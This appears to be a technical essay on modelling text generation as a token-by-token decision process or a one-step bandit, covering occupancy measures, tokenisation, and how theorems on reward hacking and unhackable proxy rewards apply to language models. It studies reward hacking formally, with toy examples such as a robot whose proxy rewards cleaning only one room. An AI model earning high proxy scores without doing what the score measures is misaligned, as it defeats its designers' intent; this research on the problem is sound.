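# Text generation as a token-by-token decision process or a one-step bandit: what happens to theorems on reward hacking and regret

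## How can text generation be written as a decision problem?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a sampler picks one. Developers first train the network to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Most then fine-tune it with reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a numerical rating, and shifts towards behaviour that gets higher ratings. The rating may come from people who compare answers, from a second network that imitates their judgments, or from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is right.

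To use reinforcement learning on text, we have to decide what counts as an action. One option is to treat each token as an action, so a 300-token response is a sequence of 300 decisions. The other is to treat the whole response as a single action, chosen from an extremely large set of possible responses. Here, *framing* means the choice between these two descriptions.

The choice matters because researchers proved the main formal results on reward hacking for decision problems far more general than text generation. Reward hacking occurs when a model earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted the score to measure. Anyone who applies those results to a language model has to know how much of them still holds in this special case.

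### Markov decision processes and bandits

The general problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). An example is a delivery robot that moves between the rooms of a building. The state $s$ is the robot's current situation, such as the room it is in. The action $a$ is what it does next, such as trying a door. The transition rule $P(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. On a slippery floor, for example, the robot may aim for the east door and end up in the north room. The reward $r(s,a)$ is the number the robot receives for taking action $a$ in state $s$, such as 1 for putting a parcel down in the right place. The starting distribution $\rho(s_0)$ gives the probability that an episode begins in state $s_0$. "Markov" means that the transition rule depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to contain everything about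 the past that affects the future.

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. It is the part that training changes. When the robot follows a policy for an episode of $T$ steps, it collects a return:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and gives later rewards less weight, except at $\gamma = 1$, where the return is a plain sum. Returns vary randomly from episode to episode, so we compare policies by their expected return $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G]$, the average over many episodes.

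The occupancy measure records where a policy spends its time:

$$d^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \, \Pr(s_t = s,\ a_t = a \mid \pi)$$

With $\gamma = 1$, this is a visit count, the average number of times per episode that the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$. If it tries the lobby's east door three times in half of its episodes and never in the other half, that entry is 1.5. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (Zhu, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) divides the sum by the length of the episode, so the entries are fractions that add up to 1. Either way, the expected return depends on the policy only through these numbers. In the undivided version, it is the sum of each count times the reward for that state and action, $J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} d^\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a)$.

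Regret measures how far a policy falls short of the best one:

$$\text{Reg}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J(\pi') - J(\pi)$$

When a learner changes its policy between episodes, using $\pi_k$ in episode $k$, its regret over $K$ episodes is the sum of these shortfalls, $\sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{Reg}(\pi_k)$. A low total means that the learner found good behaviour without going through many episodes of bad behaviour. These formulas use the return under the true reward, which expresses what the designers want, even if training uses an imperfect proxy.

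A contextual bandit is an MDP in which every episode lasts one step. A context $x$ arrives, the learner picks an action $y$, it receives $R(x,y)$, and that is the end of it. The expected return shrinks to

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho,\ y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[R(x,y)]$$

A website that picks an advertisement for each visitor faces a bandit problem, because it learns whether the visitor clicked on the advertisement it showed but nothing about the others. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation* (Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy, 2016) describes a gambler who pulls one arm per round and wants to get as close as possible to the best achievable payout without knowing beforehand which machine is best. Regret measures how far the gambler falls short of that payout.

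### One token at a time

In the token-level MDP the state is the prompt together with the tokens written so far, $s_t = (x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$. Such a state is a *prefix*. The action is the next token $y_t$, and the transition appends it:

$$P(s' \mid s, a) = 1 \ \text{ if } s' \text{ is } s \text{ followed by } a, \quad \text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

Transitions in text generation are deterministic, because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same new text. All the randomness is in the policy, that is, in the model's own sampling. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey organised around the parts of an MDP, identifies this as a key difference from ordinary reinforcement learning. The state has to be the full text so far for the Markov property to hold. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human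 Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a sentence about a quick brown fox, where the latest word, "brown", carries too little information about the earlier text to serve as the state.

An episode ends when the model writes a special end-of-sequence token or when the text reaches a maximum length $H$. Zhu and colleagues have the reward model score the sequence in both cases. The length limit also makes the number of states finite and rules out episodes that never end. Because episodes vary in length, some authors pad the short ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) pads every finished response by repeating the end token until the response reaches length $H$.

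The reward is usually terminal, meaning that it is zero at every step until the last, when the finished response receives a single score $R(x,y)$. The reason is often practical. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) trained a summariser with a classifier that judges whether an article supports a summary. The classifier had been trained on complete, grammatical sentences, so its scores for partial summaries would have meant little. They therefore set the reward to zero on every token except the end token. The token-level MDP also allows rewards at earlier steps. Yang and colleagues, for example, describe process reward models, which score the separate steps of a chain of reasoning.

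The discount factor $\gamma$ is commonly set to 1 so that the length of a response does not affect how much its score counts. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 for a correct answer that ends at the 500th token would count as only $0.99^{499}$, or about 0.007, and a model could gain a lot by writing shorter responses.

Each action appends one token, so removing the last token from a prefix gives the only state that could have come before it. Exactly one sequence of actions therefore leads from the prompt to any given prefix, and the states reachable from a prompt form a tree. The prompt is the root, each token is a branch, and the finished responses are the leaves. The states in the robot's building don't form a tree, because the robot can reach the north-east room by going north and then east or east and then north, and it can walk in circles. In text generation, a different order of tokens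 gives a different string, as with "ab" and "ba", and a state can't recur because the text only gets longer.

Zhu and colleagues define states as plain strings of tokens, so the string "ab" might be the prompt "ab" with nothing written yet, or the prompt "a" after the model has added "b". Recording where the prompt ends distinguishes these cases and gives each prompt a separate tree. Each tree branches on tokens rather than visible words. If a vocabulary contains both a word and its pieces, the model can spell the same sentence along several branches, and each spelling is its own leaf.

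Because only one path leads to each response, the probability of a response is the product of the token probabilities along that path:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

In an MDP with several routes to the same state, one would have to add up the probabilities of all of them.

### The whole response at once

In the response-level bandit, the prompt $x$ is the context and the complete response $y$ is the action. The model samples $y$ with probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ and receives the reward $R(x,y)$, and the episode ends after that one step. The network still generates the response token by token, but this formulation omits the individual token choices.

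| | Token-level MDP | Response-level bandit |
|---|---|---|
| State | prompt and tokens so far | prompt |
| Action | next token | whole response |
| Next state | old state with the token appended | none, the episode ends |
| Reward | usually 0 until the last token, then the score | the score |
| Steps per episode | up to the maximum length | 1 |

The one-step bandit has an enormous number of actions. Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, calculate that a sentence of twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about $10^{94}$ possible versions, of which the learner tries only one. In the token-level MDP, the learner chooses among only 50,000 tokens at each of twenty steps, but there are roughly $2 \times 10^{89}$ states in which it could have to choose.

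*One Framework to Rule Them All* (Cai, 2025) gives the usual condition for treating a reinforcement learning problem as a contextual bandit, which is that actions have no effect on the next state. Text generation meets this condition if each action is a whole response, even though the tokens within it depend on one another, because the next prompt comes from the training set whatever the model wrote last time. It does not meet the condition if each action is a single token, since every token fully determines the next state. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists the absence of state transitions among the differences between fine-tuning from human feedback and standard reinforcement learning, while Yang and colleagues describe a transition after every token. These descriptions are consistent, because Lambert treats the whole response as the action and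 Yang and colleagues treat each token as one. Both assume a single prompt and a single response, and the bandit condition can fail if a user or a tool adds text partway through.

The environment in text generation is deterministic, so the learner doesn't need to explore how it behaves. Kaufmann and colleagues see this as the main appeal of the bandit formulation, but it applies equally to the token-level MDP, where the appending rule is just as predictable. The bandit formulation does make this simplicity easier to see and simpler training methods easier to derive.

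When the discount is 1, the two framings assign the same expected return to the same model. With a terminal reward, the token-level episode that produces $y$ has return $R(x,y)$ and probability $\pi(y \mid x)$, so the expected return is the same sum over responses in both framings. If rewards arrive at several tokens, we can define $R(x,y)$ as their sum. Many different assignments of rewards to tokens give the same total.

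### Four responses

A small example is enough to check most of the claims about the two framings by hand. The vocabulary has two tokens, a and b, and every response is exactly two tokens long, so no end token is needed. The four possible responses to a fixed prompt are aa, ab, ba and bb.

The tree has the prompt at the top. Its left branch leads to the prefix a and its right branch to the prefix b. From a, two branches lead to aa and ab, and from b, two lead to ba and bb. The bottom row holds finished responses, so there are only three decision nodes, which are the bare prompt, the prefix a and the prefix b.

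A policy assigns one number to each decision node, the probability of writing a there. Suppose a model writes a with probability 0.6 at the start, 0.7 after an a, and 0.75 after a b.

| Response | First token | Second token | Probability of the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.42 |
| ab | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| ba | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| bb | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

In the response-level bandit, the last column is the whole policy: four arms whose probabilities add up to 1. The token probabilities can be recovered from it. The chance of starting with a is $0.42 + 0.18 = 0.6$, and the chance of a second a after the first is $0.42 / 0.6 = 0.7$. Both descriptions have three free numbers, because four probabilities with a fixed sum leave three to choose. So if every policy is allowed, any distribution over responses is available in both framings. The policies match one-to-one unless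 the model never uses one of the first tokens. If it never begins with b, for example, its probabilities after a b don't affect the distribution over responses, so many token policies correspond to the same bandit policy. All of this assumes that the probabilities at each node can be set independently, which a real network can't do because it computes them from shared weights.

Suppose a grader gives a reward of 1 for ab and 0 for every other output. The tree and the list of arms both give an expected return of 0.18. The best policy always writes ab and gets a return of 1, so this model's regret is 0.82 per episode. A learner that kept the policy unchanged for 100 episodes would accumulate a regret of 82.

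### Where the two framings came from

Machine translation researchers were using both descriptions years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. Sokolov and colleagues wanted a translation system to learn from a user who rates translations but never supplies a correct one. In each round, their algorithm received a sentence, sampled one translation, got a loss for that translation alone, and adjusted its weights. They simulated the user's ratings with BLEU, which automatically scores overlap with a human translation, and hid the human translation from the learner. The algorithm started with a system trained on one kind of text and had to learn to pick better candidates from its output on another kind, news commentary. Corpus BLEU rose from 0.258 to 0.271, compared with 0.285 for a system trained on news commentary with full access to the human translations.

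They borrowed the bandit literature's form of feedback, in which each attempt receives one score. They proved that the algorithm converges to a critical point of the expected loss, where the gradient is zero. This guarantee is much weaker than a bound on regret. They also distinguished their method from earlier language work that had framed the problem as a sequence of states, with actions and rewards at each state. Both framings therefore already existed in 2016.

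A year later *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (2017) extended the approach from linear models to recurrent neural networks. Nguyen and colleagues used both framings in one paper. They stated the problem as a bandit, in which the algorithm receives a source sentence, produces a translation and receives a rating. They solved it as an MDP, in which each word of the translation is an action and the state is the vector of numbers that the network carries from word to word. They trained a second network to predict the finished translation's rating from each partial translation. Each word in the sampled translation then received credit equal to the actual rating minus the prediction at that point. An earlier attempt, with a network that scored each possible next word, had not given reasonable results, and they attributed this partly to the reward arriving only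 when the translation was complete.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert traces in language models to work from 2019, kept this division of labour. People compare two complete responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns a score $R(x,y)$ such that the probability of preferring response $y^w$ to response $y^l$ is

$$\frac{e^{R(x,y^w)}}{e^{R(x,y^w)} + e^{R(x,y^l)}}$$

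That formula contains no individual tokens, but the optimisation that follows works on tokens. It typically uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. PPO gives the learned score as a reward at the last token, adds at every token a term that ties the model to the reference policy (the model as it was before reinforcement learning), and estimates values for partial responses. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) calls this "an interesting contradiction", since the reward is treated like a bandit's while the optimisation runs per token. "Mixture" seems a better word, because the four-response example gives the same expected return in both framings if the extra term is left aside, so training on tokens still maximises the reward model's score for whole responses. PPO does go beyond the bandit description by estimating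 values for partial responses, which a one-step problem doesn't have.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), from 2023, stayed with the bandit throughout. Its derivation starts from the policy that maximises the score minus a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In a bandit, that policy has a closed form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

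The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. In practice nobody can compute it, because it is a sum over all possible responses. But the equation can be turned round to express the score through the policy:

$$R(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The preference formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the term with $Z(x)$ cancels. The resulting training loss depends only on the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, so a developer can minimise it on a dataset of comparisons without a separate reward model or sampling new text. Rafailov and colleagues later derived the same loss in the token-level MDP.

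Since then, authors have tended to choose whichever framing suits their method. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that much earlier work used the bandit, but they choose the token-level MDP because they want to add feedback on single tokens, which a bandit cannot represent. Cai instead rewrites a range of training algorithms as bandit methods and derives a new algorithm, but does not test it experimentally. Yang and colleagues base their 2026 survey on the token-level form. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *CPGD*, define both forms and describe both as widely considered. They then state their training objective for whole responses, prove that it converges, and implement it as a sum over tokens.

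## What do occupancy measures become in a tree of tokens?

The robot's visit counts can exceed 1, but in a tree of tokens a language model reaches each prefix at most once. The visit count of a prefix is therefore the probability that the model writes it, so an occupancy measure for text holds the same information as the list of response probabilities.

### From visit counts to response probabilities and back

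In the four-response example, with three decision nodes and two tokens, the model's occupancy measure has six entries. There is no discounting here.

| Prefix | Next token | Product along the path | Occupancy | Responses that pass through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | a | 0.6 | 0.60 | aa, ab |
| none | b | 0.4 | 0.40 | ba, bb |
| a | a | 0.6 × 0.7 | 0.42 | aa |
| a | b | 0.6 × 0.3 | 0.18 | ab |
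| b | a | 0.4 × 0.75 | 0.30 | ba |
| b | b | 0.4 × 0.25 | 0.10 | bb |

The last four entries are the response probabilities, and the first two are sums of them. The model starts with a exactly when it writes aa or ab, so 0.60 = 0.42 + 0.18. The six entries therefore contain the same information as the four response probabilities.

The same argument works for any tree. Take a prefix $s = (x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$ and a next token $a$. The model can be at $s$ only at step $t$, and only one path leads there, so

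$$d^\pi(s,a) = \pi(a \mid s) \prod_{i=1}^{t-1} \pi(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

The model writes $a$ at $s$ exactly when its finished response begins with the tokens of $s$ followed by $a$. Adding up those responses gives

$$d^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{y \text{ begins with } sa} \pi(y \mid x)$$

If $a$ is the last token of a response, the sum has one term, the probability of that response. The map between response distributions and occupancy measures uses only addition in both directions, so it is linear. Averaging two response distributions therefore averages their occupancy measures in the same proportions. Token probabilities don't average this way, because a response's probability is the product of its token probabilities.

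In *Correlated Proxies*, a paper on preventing reward hacking, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) derive the product formula by assuming that the environment is deterministic and that exactly one sequence of actions leads to each state. They note that the second assumption rarely holds, even among deterministic MDPs.

The tree structure also makes an episode's return depend only on its final state. Two episodes that end in the same token sequence after the same prompt went through the same prefixes, so any rewards along the way were the same too. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models fine-tuning from human feedback as an MDP with deterministic transitions, terminal states that end every episode, and returns that depend only on the final state. It lists the last property as a separate assumption, but in a tree that property follows from the structure.

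### Counting dimensions

Of the six entries in the table, the two at the prompt have to add up to 1. The two after an a have to add up to the entry for writing that a, and likewise after a b. These three constraints leave three free numbers, as many as in the response-level bandit.

In general, let the vocabulary have $V$ tokens and let every response have length $H$. The number of decision nodes is

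$$1 + V + V^2 + \dots + V^{H-1} = \frac{V^H - 1}{V - 1}$$

Each node where a token is chosen has $V - 1$ free probabilities, because the probabilities must sum to 1. There are $(V^H - 1)/(V - 1)$ such nodes, so the tree has $V^H - 1$ free probabilities in total. The set of all probability distributions over the $V^H$ possible responses, called a simplex, has the same dimension.

The number of finished responses is one more than the number of free token probabilities, even when responses differ in length. A bare prompt has one open end and no free probabilities. Turning an open end into a decision node with $k$ possible next tokens removes one end and adds $k$, so the number of ends grows by $k - 1$, which is also the number of free probabilities at that node. The difference therefore stays at one until the tree is complete and every end is a finished response.

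Lemma 1 of *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives such a count for every finite MDP. It concerns open sets of policies, in which every action probability can move slightly up or down. The occupancy measures of such a set fill an open region of dimension $|S|(|A| - 1)$, where $|S|$ is the number of states and $|A|$ the number of actions. The map between policies and occupancy measures is one-to-one and continuous in both directions.

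In the proof, every policy in an open set takes every action with positive probability, so it reaches every state, and dividing each action's visit count by the total for its state gives back the policy. Skalse and colleagues then bound the dimension of the set of visit counts from above. Potential-based shaping, which adds the change in a function of the state to each step's reward, can change a reward in $|S| - 1$ independent ways without altering any policy's return. Since the return is the sum of visit counts times rewards, each of these ways rules out one direction of variation in the visit counts. Their fixed total rules out one more. A theorem from topology then shows that the policies' visit counts fill all the remaining dimensions.

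If the states are the decision nodes and the actions are the $V$ tokens, the lemma's formula gives $V^H - 1$, which matches the count above. Finished responses don't count toward $|S|$ because the model has no tokens left to choose.

The tree also gives us the shape of the region, which the general lemma doesn't provide. One example in Skalse and colleagues' paper is in effect a robot with two rooms that decides at every step which room to be in next. It has four deterministic policies: always choose the first room, always choose the second, stay put, and always switch. The dimension is $2 \times (2 - 1) = 2$, so the four occupancy measures are the corners of a quadrilateral in a plane, and its diagonals cross. With the paper's discount of 0.5 and an even chance of starting in either room, an even mixture of "always first" and "always second" has the same visit counts as three parts "stay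 put" to one part "switch", even though the robot moves quite differently in the two cases.

The four deterministic behaviours in the token example (always aa, always ab and so on) are the corners of a tetrahedron. Every point in a tetrahedron is a mixture of its corners in exactly one way. A text generator's visit counts therefore determine how often it produces each response, regardless of how it chooses.

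### Policies with a memory

The robot might follow a rule that depends on its past, such as "leave this room by the door you didn't come in through". Its state records only the room, so this rule is not an ordinary policy, which gives a probability for each action in each state. Such a rule is called a history-dependent policy. An ordinary policy that stays the same at every step is called stationary.

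In the token-level MDP the distinction disappears, because the state is the history. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) calls this property "accretive", meaning that all earlier states and actions can be worked out from the current state. A rule that depends on the whole history therefore depends only on the prefix, so it is already an ordinary policy.

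A coin flipped before the episode begins is a harder case, because the prompt doesn't show the result. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent in a hallway. If the agent mixes the policies "always go left" and "always go right", it picks a direction once and sticks to it, whereas if it mixes their action probabilities, it picks again at every step. They point out that the first kind of mixture is typically not a stationary policy.

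A row of three rooms with an exit at each end gives a numerical example. A robot starts in the west or east room with equal probability, flips a coin once to choose a direction, and keeps going that way until it exits. In half of all episodes it leaves at once, and in the other half it walks through all three rooms. A stationary policy can produce the same visit counts. In an end room, it takes the exit with probability 2/3 and walks inward with probability 1/3, and in the middle room it goes either way with probability 1/2. Under both policies, the robot takes the exit from each end room 0.5 times per episode, walks inward from each end room 0.25 times, and leaves the middle room 0.25 times in each direction. But under the stationary policy it sometimes turns back in the middle room, which it never does under the first policy.

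That the counts can be matched is no accident of this hallway. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) gives the general result for discounted MDPs, which is that every history-dependent policy has a stationary policy with the same occupancy measure. What a stationary policy may fail to reproduce is the paths. (If the robot always started in the middle room, it could reproduce those as well, because being in an end room would tell it which way the coin had landed.)

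In the tree, a single token policy can always reproduce the response probabilities of a mixture of policies. For example, an even mixture of "always aa" and "always bb" produces each response half the time. A token policy that picks a or b with equal probability and then repeats it does the same, because the first token identifies which of the two policies was drawn. Averaging their token probabilities at every node would instead give 0.5 everywhere, and each of the four possible responses would appear a quarter of the time.

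For a general mixture, with weight $\lambda$ on $\pi_1$ and $1 - \lambda$ on $\pi_2$, the linear map gives the token probabilities directly:

$$\pi_\lambda(a \mid s) = \frac{\lambda\, d^{\pi_1}(s,a) + (1-\lambda)\, d^{\pi_2}(s,a)}{\lambda\, d^{\pi_1}(s) + (1-\lambda)\, d^{\pi_2}(s)}$$

Here $d^\pi(s)$ is the probability of reaching $s$. The formula is an average that weights each policy in proportion to its probability of writing the prefix. Suppose we mix the model in the table evenly with a policy that always writes ab. The table's model starts with a in 60% of episodes, and the other policy always does. After an a, the mixture writes a second a with probability 0.42 / 1.6, or about 0.26, whereas a plain average of 0.7 and 0 would give 0.35.

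If the probabilities at every node can vary freely, the set of token policies contains every mixture of its members. Skalse and colleagues' theorem on unhackable rewards has a very short proof for sets with this property.

### What the correspondence needs

The formulas so far assume no discounting. With a discount $\gamma$ below 1, the entry for the token at position $t$ is multiplied by $\gamma^{t-1}$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, for example, the entry 0.42 at position 2 becomes 0.378. *SequenceMatch* (Cundy and Ermon, 2023), which treats language modelling as walking through a tree of partial sequences, gives the same formula up to a constant. The factor is the same for all entries at the same depth, so we can divide it out, and the map to response probabilities is still linear and invertible.

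Discounting changes the returns. If all responses have the same length, a nonzero discount shrinks every terminal reward by the same factor, so policies keep their ranking. If lengths differ, the bandit that matches the token-level MDP must give a response of $T$ tokens a reward of $\gamma^{T-1} R(x,y)$ instead of $R(x,y)$. Laidlaw and colleagues define a contextual bandit as an MDP with $\gamma = 0$, which is fine when the action is a whole response, but in the token tree it would erase any reward after the first token.

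The prompts also have to come from a fixed distribution. If a prompt appears in 20% of episodes, every visit count in its tree is multiplied by 0.2. These factors don't depend on the policy, so the map from response probabilities to visit counts stays linear. If the model's answers affected which prompts came next, the factors would change with the policy and the map would no longer be linear.

Finally, episodes must end. If they don't, an MDP that revisits its states can have infinite visit counts, and a stationary policy may then be unable to match the counts of a history-dependent one. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) has a counterexample with one state and two actions. A policy picks either action with probability 1/2 at the first step and then picks the first action forever, so the second action has an expected visit count of 1/2. Under a stationary policy, that count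 is infinite if the second action has positive probability and 0 otherwise, so it can't be 1/2.

This exact failure can't happen with text, because a prefix never recurs, so its visit count never exceeds 1. But without a maximum length, a model that writes "a" forever and one that writes "b" forever both give probability 0 to every finished response, even though their visit counts differ. A length limit rules this out.

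The tree structure also depends on which actions the model can take. Cundy and Ermon add a backspace action that deletes the last token, so the model can undo a bad choice, and they report better results than ordinary training on text generation and arithmetic. With a backspace, the same string can occur at several steps. If the model deletes its first token with probability 0.1 each time it has just written it, it visits the bare prompt 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times per episode on average, and that number is no longer a probability. Memory also matters again, because a rule such as "after deleting an a, write b" depends on a deleted token that the current string doesn't contain.

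### When different policies produce the same text

Visit counts, like response probabilities, don't show what a model would do at a prefix it never reaches. Skalse and colleagues make the same point for MDPs in general. A language model's last layer usually gives every token a positive probability, so strictly speaking the model can reach every prefix. But many samplers discard unlikely tokens. A user can still see how the model behaves after those tokens by supplying the first words of the response and letting the model continue.

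Tokenisation causes a second kind of duplication, since several leaves of the tree can spell the same string. The model only gives probabilities for token sequences, so the probability of a string is the sum over all the token sequences that spell it, as *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations* (2021) points out. The map from occupancy measures to distributions over strings is still linear but many-to-one.

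The number of spellings grows quickly with the length of the string. A string of ten letters has 512 if every run of letters inside it is a token, because each of the nine gaps may or may not be a boundary. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) proves that computing the exact sum over spellings is #P-hard, so no efficient method is known. In practice one spelling tends to dominate the sum. *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) estimated the sum by sampling and compared it with the usual practice of scoring only the default spelling. The gap in log-likelihood was at most 0.5% in most cases, but it was larger for text with long, complex words.

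For the theorems, it is safer to keep token sequences as the states than to merge sequences that spell the same string. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) draws the spellings of one string as routes through a diagram whose nodes are positions in the string. These routes split and meet again, so merging would replace the tree with a graph in which the visit count for a position is a sum over several routes. Merging would also discard information that can affect the model's output. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) found that models trained to follow instructions cope surprisingly well with unusual spellings, and that a more intuitive spelling can even improve their performance in arithmetic and code. A model can thus continue differently after two spellings of the same text. If token sequences remain the states, a reward model that takes only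 the text as input gives equal scores to leaves with the same text.

### What is left of occupancy measures as a tool

For the robot, an occupancy measure is a summary. In a building with ten rooms and four doors in each, it has 40 entries, however many routes the robot can take. For text, it is longer than the list of response probabilities. The four-response example has six entries, and any larger tree also has more entries than responses. Visit counts also don't make it possible to state new requirements. A rule that at most 1% of responses may begin with an apology limits a few visit counts, but it can equally be written as a limit on a sum of response probabilities.

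The two descriptions do give different distances between policies. If we use a policy's response probabilities as coordinates, "always aa" is $\sqrt{2}$ away from each of "always ab", "always ba" and "always bb". If we use the occupancy measure, "always aa" and "always ab" share their first step and differ in two entries, so they are still $\sqrt{2}$ apart, but "always aa" and "always ba" differ in four entries and are 2 apart. The gap grows with response length. With 300 tokens, two policies that always give the same response except for the last token are $\sqrt{2}$ apart. If only the first token differs, they are $\sqrt{600}$ apart, or about 24.5, even though the other 299 tokens are identical.

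These distances depend on where two responses diverge and have little to do with meaning. An answer that opens with "Yes" and one that opens with "Sure" are as far apart as two answers of that length can be. A linear map preserves mixtures, straight lines and the ranking of policies under a reward. It doesn't preserve lengths or angles, so a result that uses the angle between two rewards can depend on the framing.

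The difference also matters when developers train a model to imitate examples. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) describes a token version and a response version. In the token version, a second network learns to tell the expert's prefix-token pairs from the model's, and its judgments become a reward at every step. The response version compares whole responses. A model that matches the expert exactly in one version also does so in the other, because the distribution over prefix-token pairs and the distribution over responses determine each other. When the match is inexact, the two versions can measure the error differently, because an early mistake changes the frequencies of many more prefix-token pairs than a late one.

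The paper's proposed method discards information that both versions keep. It reduces each response to eight numbers, such as its length and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, and matches only those. The model therefore can't learn anything from the examples that the numbers don't capture.

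## Does the theorem against unhackable proxies survive, and is it still surprising?

Skalse and colleagues' main theorem rules out almost every unhackable proxy, meaning one for which a policy with a higher proxy return never has a lower true return. It relies on the expected return being linear in the visit counts. The theorem holds for text generation and has a short proof there. In the response-level bandit, it is close to a fact about utility that goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944.

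### Definitions and theorem

Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected returns of a policy under two rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$. Skalse and colleagues call the rewards *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

A true reward $R_1$ and a proxy $R_2$ are hackable if there are two policies $\pi'$ and $\pi$ such that switching from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. If no such pair exists, the rewards are *unhackable*. The definition doesn't depend on how a learner might get from one policy to the other, because Skalse and colleagues didn't want to assume anything about the path training takes.

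One of their examples is a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is worth 1 to the owner, but the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic. Cleaning only the attic has a proxy return of 1 and a true return of 1. Cleaning only the other two rooms has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 2, so the rewards are hackable.

Some pairs of rewards are unhackable simply because one reward is trivial or the two are equivalent. A reward is *trivial* on a set of policies if they all have the same return, so there is no ordering for another reward to reverse. Two rewards are *equivalent* if they put the policies in the same order. Unhackability is slightly weaker than equivalence because it allows two policies to tie under one reward and differ under the other. It is symmetric but not transitive, since a constant reward is unhackable with respect to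 every other reward.

The most attractive kind of unhackable proxy would be a *simplification*, which turns some of the true reward's strict preferences into ties, keeps all existing ties and never reverses a preference. A pass mark might seem to simplify a percentage grade this way.

Theorem 1 concerns any set of policies that contains an open set, where every action probability has some leeway. If two rewards are unhackable and non-trivial on such a set, they are equivalent on it. This also rules out non-trivial simplifications. Corollary 1 applies the theorem to the set of all stationary policies. Corollary 2 applies it to two smaller sets that a developer might hope were safer:

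- the policies whose return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, for any $\varepsilon > 0$
- the policies that give some action a probability of at least $\delta$ in every state, for any $\delta < 1$

### The general proof

In the four-response example, the visit counts of all policies form a solid tetrahedron. Under a non-trivial reward, policies with the same expected return lie on a plane through the tetrahedron, and the return rises steadily from one side of the plane to the other.

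We can pick a point inside the tetrahedron and draw the plane for each reward through it. If the planes cross, they divide the space around the point into four wedges. In one of these wedges, $J_1$ is higher than at the chosen point and $J_2$ is lower. Points in that wedge close to the chosen point belong to actual policies, so the pair of rewards is hackable. The pair is also hackable if the planes coincide but the returns rise in opposite directions.

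For an unhackable pair, then, the planes coincide and the returns rise in the same direction. Because returns are linear, the planes of equal return through all other points are parallel to these. Policies that tie under one reward therefore tie under the other, and both rewards rank all policies in the same order. The same argument holds in a larger MDP, where the region has more dimensions.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a paper about errors in learned models of an environment, also derives the theorem, but with a different proof. It treats each return as a function of the policy's action probabilities, which is generally nonlinear, and compares the gradients of the two returns. If a small change to some policy raises one return and lowers the other, the pair of rewards is hackable. If the gradients point in the same direction wherever both are nonzero, the rewards are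 equivalent.

### A shorter proof by mixing the best and the worst policy

Skalse and colleagues give an easier argument for the case where policies can depend on history. These are the ordinary policies in the token-level MDP, so the argument covers all of them. Suppose that two rewards are unhackable and neither is trivial.

1. Some policy is best under both rewards. To find it, take the policies with the highest $J_1$ and choose one of them with the highest $J_2$. Call it $\pi^*$. Any policy with a still higher $J_2$ would have a lower $J_1$, which would make the pair hackable. The same reasoning gives a policy $\pi_\bot$ that is worst under both.
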